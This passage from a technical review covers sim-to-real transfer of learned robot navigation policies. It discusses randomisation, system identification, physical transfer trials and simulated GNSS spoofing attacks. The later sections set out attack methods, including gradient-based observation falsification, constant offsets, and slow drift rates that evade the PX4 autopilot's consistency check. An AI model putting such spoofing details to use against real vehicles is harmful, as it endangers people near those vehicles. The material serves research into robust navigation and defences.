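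A simulator can easily include persistent noise, but someone has to choose the noise's time constant, τ. *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel, 2020) warns that a wrong τ can make a navigation filter's estimate of its own accuracy wrong. It derives noise models that keep this estimate conservative when τ is known only to lie within a range. Measured errors can also require a different formula. *Radio Map Construction with Post-Hoc Location Calibration under Quasi-Static Positioning Errors* (2026) recorded the positioning errors of two smartphones and fitted a model in which each error depends on the previous two.

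### Varying the simulator

In domain randomisation, engineers list the quantities they cannot determine exactly, such as friction, delay and sensor error. They choose a range for each, train one policy across all the ranges and deploy it on the vehicle without further training.

Lee and Joe based some of their ranges on measurements. Their 30-kilogram robot steers each of its four wheels separately. They sent the same step commands to the physical and simulated motors and compared the responses. They also spent ten minutes recording the position from a stationary RTK receiver, a GNSS receiver that uses a reference station to reach centimetre accuracy.

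| Quantity | Measured | Range in training |
|---|---|---|
| Motor delay | 40 ms on average | 10–40 ms |
| Position noise | 0.007 m | 0.04–0.10 m |
| Heading noise | 0.9° | 0.3–2.0° |

The position noise in training was 6 to 14 times the measured value, a generous margin. The training range for motor delay left no margin because it stopped at the measured average. The constant position offset in training was at most 1 centimetre. The scatter in a stationary receiver's position readings does not reveal an offset that lasts for the whole ten minutes, so the measurement is of little use for estimating the slow errors discussed above.

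Lee and Joe compared the learned controller with Pure Pursuit, a standard geometric method that steers towards a point ahead on the path. Both followed a recorded path at 0.6 m/s. The sideways error (root mean square) was:

| Surface | Pure Pursuit | Learned controller | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rough ground | 4.8 cm | 4.5 cm | 6% |
| Grass | 5.1 cm | 4.2 cm | 17% |
| Grass on a 10-degree slope | 10.3 cm | 8.1 cm | 22% |

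The learned controller was better both in simulation and outdoors. Such a ranking can reverse between simulation and the physical vehicle, which *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls a performance flip. On the slope, however, the learned controller's error was 1.8 times the simulated value. Lee and Joe did not test a policy trained without randomisation, so their results cannot show how much the randomisation contributed. The task was also limited to path following, with no obstacles to avoid.

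Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each factor separately, but only in simulation. They tested a policy trained in a simulator without disturbances, adding one disturbance at a time in scenes with moving obstacles. Failing to detect 30 per cent of those obstacles lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points at every obstacle density. Sensor noise, delays and a changed motor response each lowered it by roughly 1 to 3 points. All the disturbances together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the densest scenes.

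They then retrained policies with these disturbances switched on. One type of policy received a two-second history of the robot's and the obstacles' motion, while the other acted on the current observation only. Each scene's success rate comes from 10,000 trials with the disturbances present, and the table shows averages over six scenes:

| Policy | Clean training only | Retrained with disturbances |
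|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 92.9% | 77.3% |
| With history | 90.5% | 94.1% |

Randomisation helped one policy and made the other much worse. This is consistent with the theorem by Chen and colleagues, which assumed a policy with memory, but a lack of memory does not explain the whole pattern. Nearly all of the loss occurred in scenes without moving obstacles, where the success rate fell from about 99 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent.

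The study also varied how often the policy acts. The final policy succeeded in 94.1 per cent of trials at 50 decisions per second, 91.1 per cent at the arena's rate of 5 per second, and 84.7 per cent at 2 per second. The physical tests, on a drone and a four-legged robot, were demonstrations without success rates, and the robots used an additional safety filter. Training used zero-mean sensor noise, and the listed disturbances include no lasting position offset.

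Randomisation can fail if the ranges are too narrow to include the physical vehicle. It can also fail if they are too wide, because a policy that has to cope with both ice and dry asphalt may drive too cautiously on either surface.

### Measuring the vehicle and learning its behaviour

In system identification, engineers instead try to make one simulator accurate. They write equations for the vehicle's motion, send the vehicle known commands and record how it moves. They then adjust quantities such as mass, friction and delay until the simulated response matches the recording, and train the policy with those values.

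Modelling even one physical limit during training can help. *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026) reports training on a parking-like task in a simple simulator and testing in Gazebo, which models motor behaviour more realistically. A policy trained with acceleration limits reached its target pose in 92 per cent of the Gazebo trials with a position tolerance of 15 centimetres, and in 69 per cent with a tolerance of 10 centimetres.

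Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, consider this approach brittle because it is sensitive to effects missing from the model and to changes in the robot over time. For example, a new payload or worn tyres can make earlier measurements wrong. If an equation in the model has the wrong form, no choice of parameter values will correct it.

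Engineers can simulate the motors with a neural network instead of an equation. They log commands and the resulting motion, then train the network to predict the motion. *KlaskTron* (2026), a robot for a table game, needed only 12.5 minutes of recorded motion. Its network received the last ten time steps, so it learned the motor delay without a separate delay model.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, applied the idea to navigation. They fitted two models to recordings of each robot:

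1. A neural network predicts how far the robot moves and turns in the next tenth of a second, given its current velocity estimate and its recent commands.
2. A linear model predicts the velocity that the robot's own software will *report*, which can differ from the true velocity.

The policy trained in a fast two-dimensional simulator that contained both models, with the current and five previous velocity readings as input. At deployment, the physical robot replaces both models. The training recordings for the four-legged Go2 contain about 44 minutes of motion.

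On the physical Go2, the new policy reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials across two indoor obstacle courses. A baseline policy trained in the unmodified simulator did so in 4 of 20. With only 20 trials, the new policy's results are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The baseline also lacked the velocity history, so the trials do not isolate the effect of the motion model.

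To separate the parts, Qian and colleagues used a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in 100 cluttered Gazebo worlds with three runs in each:

| Training set-up | Success without a planned route | Success with one |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified simulator | 72% | 81% |
| Fitted motion model only | 73% | 82% |
| All parts except the fitted motion model | 72% | 76% |
| All parts except velocity history | 73% | 81% |
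| All parts except fitted velocity readings | 76% | 84% |
| All parts | 82% | 92% |

A more accurate motion model barely helped unless the policy also had realistic velocity readings and enough history to use them. When the simulator instead calculated the velocity readings from the predicted motion, success with a planned route fell from 92 to 47 per cent. Differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance, since baseline policies from different training runs varied by nearly 6 points without a route. The Jackal's recordings also came from Gazebo, so the wheeled result shows transfer only between simulators.

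EIDA's simulator gives the policy the vehicle's exact position, and Qian and colleagues state that they do not model localisation error. Their 20 successes therefore do not show how the policy would handle a false GNSS position. A learned simulator is reliable only under conditions like those in the recordings it was trained on. Data from dry turf do not show how the vehicle skids on wet grass, and ordinary driving data contain no spoofed signals.

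Some researchers simplify the simulator instead. According to Díez and Aznar, Truong and colleagues argue that detailed physics is slow and lets a policy adapt to details that are wrong. A simulator that handles only speeds and positions leaves the rest to the robot's own controller, but the policy can then use only the behaviour that those simple commands allow. Díez and Aznar themselves adapt the image processing rather than the physics, using 45,225 simulated and 4,556 real images. They classified real images with about 91 per cent accuracy, but this figure does not measure driving success.

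### The cost of training with degraded sensors

Training on bad data can also make a policy worse when its sensors work properly. An early measurement of this cost comes from Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, a simulation study at Cranfield University. Their robot crossed a maze of 10 by 10 metres in which a randomly placed square zone added strong random errors to its 20 lidar readings. Its position input was exact throughout. With PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the success rates were:

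| Training | No noise zone | Zone of 7 by 7 m |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 83% | 35% |
| With a noise zone of 3 by 3 m | 68% | 54% |

The policy gained 19 points in the large noise zone and lost 15 in clean conditions. Noise training made TD3, another training algorithm, perform worse everywhere, including in the noise zones. Its success rate in clean conditions fell from 87 to 70 per cent.

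After training with noise, the PPO policy reached the goal more often but also crashed more often. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 runs of each policy in the maze with the large zone. The policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time in the other 50 runs, often because it stopped moving inside the zone. The policy trained with noise reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times. It had learned to keep driving when its lidar was useless, which the researchers call unacceptable where safety matters.

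The reward explains much of this behaviour. The robot gained 1 point for arriving, lost 1 for crashing, and lost 0.02 for every other step, up to the limit of 50 steps. Ignoring the discount, a robot that crashes halfway through the time limit scores about −1.5, one that waits until time runs out scores −1, and one that arrives halfway through scores about 0.5. Driving blind therefore has a higher expected reward than waiting whenever the chance of arriving exceeds about a quarter.

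In the 100-metre arena, a crash loses 10 points, arrival earns 10 and waiting scores zero. Ignoring the progress term, driving blind has a higher expected score than waiting only if the chance of arriving is above one half. Raising the crash penalty to 50 would lift that threshold to 83 per cent, but the vehicle might then stop whenever its readings look unusual.

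## Transfer trials without an attacker

To find out how often a vehicle will reach its goal, researchers have to run the same policy in a simulator and on a physical robot and count the successes in both, because measurements of motor delay or missing lidar returns do not show the success rate. Several teams have made at least part of this comparison with wheeled robots, mostly small ones driving slowly indoors.

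### Six robots

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim, tested it in a second simulator, Gazebo, and then ran it on a TurtleBot 4 Lite, a small research robot, ten times on each of four obstacle courses. For the Delft master's thesis *Toward Reliable Robot Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van Rietbergen (2022) built a three-wheeled robot and sent it along one route 20 times.

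Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, used a RoboMaster, a robot about 30 centimetres long that can drive sideways. Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, tested a camera-based policy on a Limo Pro, another small research robot. *Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning for Off-Road Navigation of an UGV* used Andabata, a 41-kilogram four-wheeled machine built for rough ground.

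Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison, in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*. They study the iw.hub, a robot that moves goods around warehouses. The researchers work for Idealworks, which develops the robot, and NVIDIA, which supplies the training software, so both companies have an interest in the result.

| Robot | Main sensors | Speed | Test site | Physical runs | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Failures on the robot |
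|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot 4 Lite | 2D lidar | About 0.14 m/s on average | Four indoor courses, goal about 5 m away | 40 | Not reported | 10, 10, 8 and 7 out of 10 | Causes not reported |
| Delft robot | 2D lidar | About 0.3 m/s on average | One indoor route of about 5 m | 20 | Up to 99%, in other surroundings | 18 out of 20 | Two collisions |
| RoboMaster | 2D lidar | Commands up to 3 m/s | Cluttered lab and small maze, sizes not reported | 4 described | 99% on open maps, 77% in mazes (mixed training) | No rate reported | Hit a wall; repeated a dead end |
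| Limo Pro | Camera | Not reported | Indoors and outdoors, sizes not reported | 10 | 69% indoors, 61% outdoors | 60% indoors, 40% outdoors | Mainly collisions with unfamiliar obstacles |
| iw.hub (best learned policy) | Camera | Not reported | Industrial hall, about 360 m² of drivable floor | About 30 per scenario | 92%, 99% and 71% in three scenarios | 100%, 100% and 83% | Collisions and timeouts |
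| Andabata | 3D lidar, GNSS | 0.3 m/s in simulation | Outdoor trail with weeds and ditches | 1 | 98%, 90% and 70% for three successive goals | Reached both goals | None |

In most rows, the simulated and physical figures come from different tests. The Delft robot's 99 per cent comes from a simulated scene with moving obstacles, and its 18 successes come from a fixed course. The simulated figures for the Limo Pro come from a TurtleBot, a different robot model. Only the iw.hub study repeated its physical scenarios in simulation with the same obstacles, starts and goals.

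The Limo Pro's rates also come from very few runs. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues report ten trials without saying how many took place outdoors. If ten is the total, the percentages fit only an even split, with three successes in five trials indoors and two in five outdoors. A policy with a true success rate of 61 per cent would succeed in two or fewer of five trials about 30 per cent of the time, so the outdoor result is not evidence of a drop in performance. The failures are more informative than the rates. The robot hit a small square kerb of a kind it had not met in training, and it sometimes reversed near the goal. The researchers attribute the reversing to a reward that penalised turning as heavily as driving backwards.

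Researchers describe most of these transfers as zero-shot, meaning that the policy had no further training on the physical robot. Zero-shot transfer can still involve considerable adjustment. Van Rietbergen had to tune the motor control because the wheels did not move in response to small speed commands. Salimpour and colleagues used physical tests to adjust their lidar processing and then retrained in simulation. They also started the robot in fairly open space, as in training, and took its position from a motion-capture system, two advantages that a navigation policy on a working vehicle would not have.

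### What a policy learns from its maps

The arena's obstacles never move, so a policy could reach the goal by learning that one layout. The RoboMaster study shows how much training maps matter. Jestel and colleagues wrote programs that generate four kinds of map, each between 10 and 20 metres across:

- sparse maps, with scattered obstacles on open ground;
- mazes of narrow corridors;
- networks of passages that meet at irregular angles;
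- tiled maps, which combine open areas, corridors and loose obstacles.

They trained one policy on each kind and a fifth on all four. Training used 4,096 simulated robots at a time and replaced the maps regularly. They then tested every policy on 1,000 new maps of each kind. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training maps | Sparse | Maze | Passages | Tiled | Average |
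|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tiled | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The policy trained on sparse maps succeeded on nearly all of the new sparse maps, so it had not memorised a layout. It had learned to steer around scattered obstacles while heading for the goal, and in mazes this habit led it to crash in 96.7 per cent of runs. In open space, the maze-trained policy drove at a speed suited to corridors, overshot the goal and sometimes circled it until time ran out.

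On each kind of map, the policy trained on all four kinds came within half a percentage point of the policy trained only on that kind, or did better. It rarely crashed, but its main weakness was getting stuck, and 19.1 per cent of its maze runs timed out.

Jestel and colleagues ran three policies on a physical robot in a maze-like course, and the robot failed in the ways that simulation had predicted. The policy trained on sparse maps drove straight towards the goal and hit a dividing wall. The one trained on all four kinds of map entered a dead end, came out and entered it again. The third policy, which had memory, explored two dead ends once each and then reached the goal. In simulation, adding memory had raised success in mazes from 70 to 81 per cent. With only one described run per policy, the physical trial cannot establish success rates.

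This experiment provides less evidence about training on a single fixed layout, because even its narrowest training used a stream of new maps. The arena has one map, one start and one goal, so a policy that succeeds there in 95 per cent of episodes may have learned to avoid obstacles, or it may have learned one route. Testing it again after moving the posts and boxes would distinguish the two.

A fixed layout does not always prevent transfer. Abi Hana and colleagues ran the reinforcement-learning stage of two policies in one crowded simulated layout with 36 objects, but they drew a new start and goal for every episode and built on a policy that had already learned from recordings in many layouts. Both policies could drive the physical robot through obstacle arrangements that differed from the training layout. Training in the arena includes neither varied starts and goals nor earlier learning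 from many layouts.

### An industrial robot and its digital twin

The iw.hub study used COMPASS, a training method developed at NVIDIA. A neural network first learns to drive from camera images by imitating a conventional planner. Reinforcement learning then trains a second network to correct the first one's commands. Abi Hana and colleagues compared three policies:

- The *general* policy trained only in NVIDIA's own simulated environments.
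- The *twin* policy also learned from a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the hall where the physical tests took place.
- The *photorealistic* policy used the same digital twin, but half of the images for its first stage had passed through Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that turns simulated video into realistic-looking footage.

The physical scenarios included an open floor, a narrow aisle with racks on one side and solid walls on the other, and a course blocked by parked robots and trolleys. Each policy drove about 30 physical trials per scenario and 300 in a simulated replica. The times below are averages over successful runs.

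| Scenario | Policy | Success, replica | Success, robot | Time, replica | Time, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | General | 90.3% | 100% | 8.5 s | 41.3 s |
| | Twin | 93.0% | 100% | 9.2 s | 38.2 s |
| | Photorealistic | 92.0% | 100% | 10.0 s | 27.0 s |
| Aisle | General | 87.7% | 83.3% | 14.0 s | 21.1 s |
| | Twin | 99.7% | 96.8% | 14.3 s | 16.5 s |
| | Photorealistic | 98.7% | 100% | 15.7 s | 13.5 s |
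| Obstacles | General | 51.3% | 6.7% | 14.4 s | 277.7 s |
| | Twin | 72.0% | 54.8% | 15.6 s | 61.0 s |
| | Photorealistic | 71.0% | 83.3% | 17.2 s | 35.0 s |

All three policies transferred without failure on the open floor. On the obstacle course, the general policy almost always failed, although it had succeeded in half of its simulated runs. A policy can therefore seem ready after an easy physical test but fail a slightly harder one.

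The kind of failure also changed. In the replica's obstacle course, nearly every failed run ended in a collision. On the robot, the twin policy failed in 45 per cent of runs but never collided, so those runs must have timed out. The robot has a safety laser scanner that stops it when something is too close, which happened an average of 1.7 times per run. For the photorealistic policy, the study reports 0.24 collisions per run on this course. That does not fit the policy's failure rate of 16.7 per cent, since any run with a collision counts as a failure.

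The conventional navigation software that Idealworks already sells with the robot reached the goal in every physical trial. The learned policies had average success rates of 65, 83 and 92 per cent across these three scenarios and a fourth with moving robots. The comparison is uneven because the conventional software had lidar and a map of the hall, while the learned policies had one camera and no map. The conventional software is still the safer choice for a customer running this robot in this hall.

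A weaker baseline can give the opposite impression. Jestel and colleagues compared their policies with a simple controller that follows a planned path at a fixed speed. In simulation, this controller succeeded in 96.8 per cent of runs at 1 metre per second, but in only 24.9 per cent at the arena's top speed of 2 metres per second, because it could not slow down for tight turns. The learned policies slowed down for such turns and worked with a speed limit of 3 metres per second. The comparison shows the value of adjusting speed, which a good conventional controller can also do.

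Both studies found that a learned policy works best when a conventional planner supplies the route. When Jestel and colleagues gave their policy the direction of the next few stretches of a planned path, its success rate in simulated mazes rose from 70 to 99 per cent. With a planner, the photorealistic policy on the iw.hub reached a distant goal hidden behind obstacles in every physical trial. In the replica, where no planner was available, none of the three policies ever reached it.

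### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

A simulator can be wrong about every success rate and still be useful for choosing between policies. If it overstates all of them by 30 points, the best policy in simulation is still the best one on the vehicle. Kadian and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed measuring this with the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient*. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated over a set of policies:

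$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of policy $i$ in simulation, $p_i$ is its score on the physical robot, and the bars mark averages over the policies. A value of 1 means the physical scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and a value near 0 means the simulated scores do not help predict the physical ones.

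Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory to create a virtual copy and ran camera-based policies in both the copy and the real laboratory. With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success in the laboratory was 0.18. A major reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it touched them. Policies learned to use this as a shortcut, but a physical robot gets stuck. After the researchers turned sliding off and adjusted other settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

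The iw.hub results allow the same calculation on much newer policies. The correlation between simulated and physical success rates is 0.97 in the aisle and 0.91 on the obstacle course. It is undefined on the open floor, because all three physical rates are 100 per cent. With only three policies, the high correlations mostly reflect the general policy being worst both in simulation and on the robot. The choice between the other two would matter more to an engineer. On the obstacle course, their success rates differed by 1 point in simulation, which is well within chance for 300 runs each, but by 28.5 points on the robot.

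The replica predicted travel times less well. In all three scenarios, the policies' order on the robot was the exact reverse of their order in the replica, with the general policy always fastest in simulation and slowest on the robot. On the open floor, where every physical run succeeded, the correlation between simulated and physical travel times was −0.96.

Abi Hana and colleagues caution against comparing absolute success rates between replica and hall, because they could reproduce object positions and starting directions only approximately and varied the replica more widely. They regard the policies' ranking as comparable, and they attribute the difference between the twin and photorealistic policies in the physical trials to the Cosmos images. That is the most likely explanation, since the two policies otherwise had the same training. A gap of 28.5 points would also be unlikely to arise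 by chance with about 30 trials each. But each policy came from a single training run, and repeating the same training can produce policies of different quality.

If the explanation is right, tests in the replica could not have shown the benefit. The replica's camera images came from the same simulator as the twin policy's training images, so a policy that also coped with realistic images had no advantage there. Similarly, any improvement that targets a difference between simulator and world will show no gain in a simulator without that difference, however many runs the engineers add.

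### Does a more realistic simulator help?

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong et al., 2022) found that camera-based navigation policies transferred better when trained with a less realistic simulation of the robot's movement. The study used three four-legged robots and two simulators. Some policies trained with detailed simulation of the robot's leg movements, and others with a simple model in which the robot's body just moved at the commanded speed. The simple model led to better transfer partly because it ran faster, which allowed far more training.

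Newer work supports the claim that a crude simulator can be enough. The RoboMaster study used a two-dimensional simulator with only lines and circles as obstacles. A policy trained in it still steered the physical robot around tables, traffic cones and footballs, which were not in its training. This was one successful run in one room, and the study did not compare the policy with one trained in a more detailed simulator.

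Abi Hana and colleagues compared two levels of physical detail in simulation. In the simple version, the robot moved exactly as commanded, while in the detailed one, simulated wheels had to turn and the robot could accelerate only gradually. The policies trained with simple motion had slightly higher success rates in four of five environments and the same rate in the fifth. The largest difference was in a simulated office (67 against 58 per cent). The researchers chose the detailed version because they expected it to match the robot better. They did not try the simple one on the robot, so the comparison does not test Truong and colleagues' finding. It does show that making the simulated vehicle easier to drive can raise success rates, which is a reason not to compare rates from different simulators.

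More realistic *images*, however, probably did help on the iw.hub. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because Truong and colleagues varied how the robot moved, while Abi Hana and colleagues varied what it saw. Qian and colleagues' simulated tests, described above, fit this pattern, since a better motion model barely helped until the policy also received realistic velocity readings. Realism seems to help most in the data that the policy relies on. For a slow vehicle that steers by GNSS, that would mean modelling persistent position errors before refining the tyre model. No physical trial has yet tested that order of priorities on the vehicles discussed here.

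### Larger and faster vehicles

Andabata is the most similar to the arena's vehicle. Its simulated test site was also 100 metres square, but it was a natural landscape with height differences of up to 16 metres. The policy had to visit three goals in succession, and its success rate fell from 98 per cent at the first to 90 at the second and 70 at the third. An earlier, hand-designed controller had success rates of 80, 73.3 and 53.3 per cent. *Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning for Off-Road Navigation of an UGV* reports 50 attempts for the comparison, but 73.3 per cent of 50 is not a whole number, so the earlier controller's figures must be based on a different number of attempts.

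The paper shows one path per controller on the physical trail, and the researchers saw no significant difference between them. The learned policy's 17-point advantage at the third goal in simulation therefore remains untested outdoors.

Andabata is also slow. Its rotating lidar takes 3.3 seconds to complete a full scan, and at 0.3 metres per second the vehicle travels 1 metre in that time. At the 2 metres per second used in the arena, it would travel 6.7 metres, more than twice the distance between some obstacles. Lee and Joe's path-following robot, the other outdoor vehicle with measured results, drove at 0.6 metres per second.

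Trials on indoor robots can show that a policy copes with a physical lidar or camera, with unfamiliar obstacles and with dead ends. Unlike braking, these abilities depend little on the vehicle's weight. With the delay and deceleration assumed earlier, a robot at 0.3 metres per second stops within 8 centimetres. If the true delay is twice the simulated one, the robot needs another 6 centimetres, and the error will probably go unnoticed. At 10 metres per second the same error adds 2 metres. A successful indoor trial is therefore almost no evidence of whether the simulator has the delay, tyre grip or braking of a fast vehicle right.

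Short routes also give a policy fewer chances to fail, so a success rate means little without the length and difficulty of the route. The TurtleBot completed 35 of its 40 runs to goals about 5 metres away. If failures occurred at the same rate per metre over the arena's 113 metres, only about 5 per cent of runs would succeed. The true figure would depend on the obstacles, which are much farther apart in the arena than on an indoor course.

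The indoor trials also did not use satellite positioning. The TurtleBot used motion capture, the RoboMaster compared its lidar readings with a saved map, and the Delft robot estimated its position from its own movement. Andabata is the only one of the six robots reported to have a GNSS receiver, and its learned policy was physically tested in only one run.

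## Attacks and defences tested only in simulation

The transfer trials did not include any attacks. Research on spoofing of learned policies has mainly used simulators, and most of it concerns drones. There appears to be no published test of spoofing against a learned ground-vehicle policy in a 100 by 100 metre arena, so all the arena figures below are calculated rather than measured. The closest work outside aviation deals with ships (*A deep reinforcement learning framework for robust maritime collision avoidance*) and with mobile robots that receive false obstacle positions (*Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization*).

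### Three ways to falsify an observation

A gradient attack exploits the learned network itself. Many training algorithms produce a *critic* alongside the policy, a second network that estimates the value $V$ of an observation, meaning the reward still to come. The gradient of $V$ shows how this estimate changes when each number in the observation changes slightly. Zongo and colleagues turn it into a one-step formula:

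$$\hat o = o - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(o)\big)$$

Here $o$ is the true observation, κ lists the largest allowed change to each number, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The attacker shifts every number by its full limit, in whichever direction lowers the estimated value.

Suppose an attacker in the arena can shift the reported position by up to 2 metres along each axis. At some point on the route, the critic's estimate falls by 0.3 for every metre east and rises by 0.8 for every metre north. Using the formula, the attacker shifts the reported position 2 metres east and 2 metres south, which lowers the estimate by 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Zongo and colleagues prove that, for a smooth critic, the formula misses the true worst case by at most an amount proportional to the square of the limits, so it is accurate for small shifts but less reliable for large ones.

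In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) repeat the calculation in several smaller steps and follow the gradient of the policy's training loss instead. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) use a cruder search against a simulated drone, trying one false position after another until the policy's output points at an obstacle. The attacker needs the policy's parameters and a good estimate of the drone's current camera image.

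A spoofed satellite signal could produce few of the changes that the gradient formula allows. The arena's policy receives 180 lidar distances, and the formula can lengthen one beam while shortening the next, but a false GNSS position changes none of them. On flat ground, the attacker can set only the east and north coordinates, from which the vehicle's software calculates the distance and direction to the goal.

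The formula also does not take the vehicle's previous reading into account. In Zongo and colleagues' tests, the limit is 60 metres on each axis, so a corrupted reading can be up to 85 metres from the true position. The next uncorrupted reading, one second later, restores the correct position. The drones fly at no more than 36 metres per second, so a simple speed check would reject many of these jumps, but the simulation has none.

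A *constant offset* adds the same false displacement to every reading. A physical signal could plausibly do this if the offset is already in place when the vehicle starts. If a 5-metre offset begins mid-run, the arena vehicle appears to move 5 metres between two readings, a speed of 25 metres per second, which the wheel sensors would immediately contradict.

A drift attack avoids the jump by limiting how fast the displacement $b$ can grow:

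$$\hat p_t = p_t + b_t, \qquad \lVert b_{t+1} - b_t \rVert \le r\,\Delta t$$

Here $p_t$ is the true position, $\hat p_t$ the reported one, $r$ the highest drift rate and $\Delta t$ the time between readings. This model is the most realistic of the three for a signal that has to get past a state estimator.

In a simulation of PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, Jung and colleagues found that a false GPS position could drift at about 1.1 metres per second without being rejected. PX4 compares each GPS reading with its own prediction and rejects the reading if a test ratio exceeds 1. The ratio stayed below 1 throughout, while the false position moved about 0.00035 degrees, or 39 metres, in 35 seconds. The paper gives two step sizes, 0.0003 and 0.00003 degrees every three seconds, but only the smaller one fits this total shift.

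### What a false position does in the arena

If the policy detects obstacles by lidar and uses GNSS only to find the goal, a constant offset in the reported position mainly changes where the vehicle stops. The vehicle stops when its reported position reaches the goal, which puts its true position at the goal minus the offset. With an arrival radius of 1 metre, any offset above 2 metres makes every run fail, even if the vehicle hits nothing. If the reported position is 12 metres west of the true one, the stopping place moves 12 metres east, beyond the arena's wall, and the run times out. A study that counted only collisions would miss both failures.

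The offset affects steering mostly near the end of the route. A sideways error of 5 metres turns the apparent direction of the goal by 2.5 degrees at the start, 113 metres from the goal, and by 27 degrees when the vehicle is 10 metres from it.

The consequences are worse if the vehicle takes its obstacles from a stored map and uses GNSS to place itself on that map, because the offset then shifts every mapped box relative to the vehicle. In the 4-metre gap, the 1-metre-wide vehicle hits a box as soon as the sideways part of the offset exceeds 1.5 metres. A 2-metre offset in a random direction exceeds that limit in 46 per cent of cases, while an attacker who chooses the direction succeeds every time. Zhang and colleagues' hopping robot, described earlier, showed the same difference between random and chosen errors.

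Many drone studies resemble the map case. In the simulation by Panda and colleagues, each obstacle is another aircraft that broadcasts its position, and the drone calculates its distance from the obstacle by subtracting its own GNSS position. A false GNSS position therefore corrupts the obstacle distances as well as the goal. On a ground vehicle with lidar, it corrupts only the goal, so results from such drone studies apply more directly to ground vehicles that depend on maps.

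Lidar does not remove the danger of collision, however. The drone in Jung and colleagues' study had a depth image, which gives a distance for every pixel, but it still crashed into an obstacle 100 metres from the start when its reported position drifted by 0.1 metres every tenth of a second. It crashed both when the target was straight behind the obstacle and when it was 30 metres to one side, with the target 150 metres from the start in each case. Jung and colleagues show example flights rather than success rates. They also ran the autopilot and the learned policy in separate simulations, so they did not test the attack on a complete system.

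They attribute the crashes to the structure of the network, which combines the image with the distance and direction to the target before it chooses an action. The same obstacle can therefore produce different actions depending on where the target appears to be. They argue that the policy gives more weight to reaching the target when it is close. Training in the arena could produce a similar habit, because the goal never moves and, if the ground around it is clear, the policy never has to avoid anything nearby. A false position near the goal could then weaken the vehicle's response to a box, even though the lidar detects it.

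### Short episodes and slow attacks

Crossing the arena's 141-metre diagonal takes 71 seconds at full speed. The table shows how far the reported position can drift during that crossing, the direct route to the goal, the episode's time limit, and a longer mission.

| Drift rate | Direct route (57 s) | Corner to corner (71 s) | Time limit (200 s) | Ten-minute mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.4 m | 4 m | 12 m |
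| 0.1 m/s | 5.7 m | 7.1 m | 20 m | 60 m |
| 1 m/s | 57 m | 71 m | 200 m | 600 m |

At 0.02 metres per second, the drift stays within the 1.5 metres of clearance on both crossings, so a test in the arena would make this attack look harmless to a vehicle that steers by map. On the ten-minute mission, the same drift exceeds 1.5 metres after 75 seconds and reaches 12 metres by the end. To use up the clearance, the drift must be at least about 0.026 metres per second on the direct route, but only 0.0025 metres per second on the ten-minute mission.

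Slow drifts are also the hardest to tell from ordinary error. On the wet grass in the earlier example, a GNSS position that drifts forward at 0.1 metres per second would exactly match the distance measured from the slipping wheels of a vehicle at full speed. Jung and colleagues' drift rate of about 1 metre per second would stand out on the same vehicle, because the GNSS and wheel measurements would differ by nearly 1 metre after the first second.

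Published simulations mostly use short attacks as well. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, limit their GPS attacks to 60 seconds. In one of Panda and colleagues' tests, the false displacement can reach its maximum of 8 metres in seven or eight seconds. These tests do not show how the same defences would handle an error that builds up over ten minutes.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to falsify observations during training. Zongo and colleagues do this for groups of small drones in two stages. They first train an ordinary policy on true observations and freeze a copy of the policy and its critic. They then train a second policy, starting from the first. At each step, with a probability between 0 and 50 per cent, the simulator replaces the true observation with one computed with the gradient formula.

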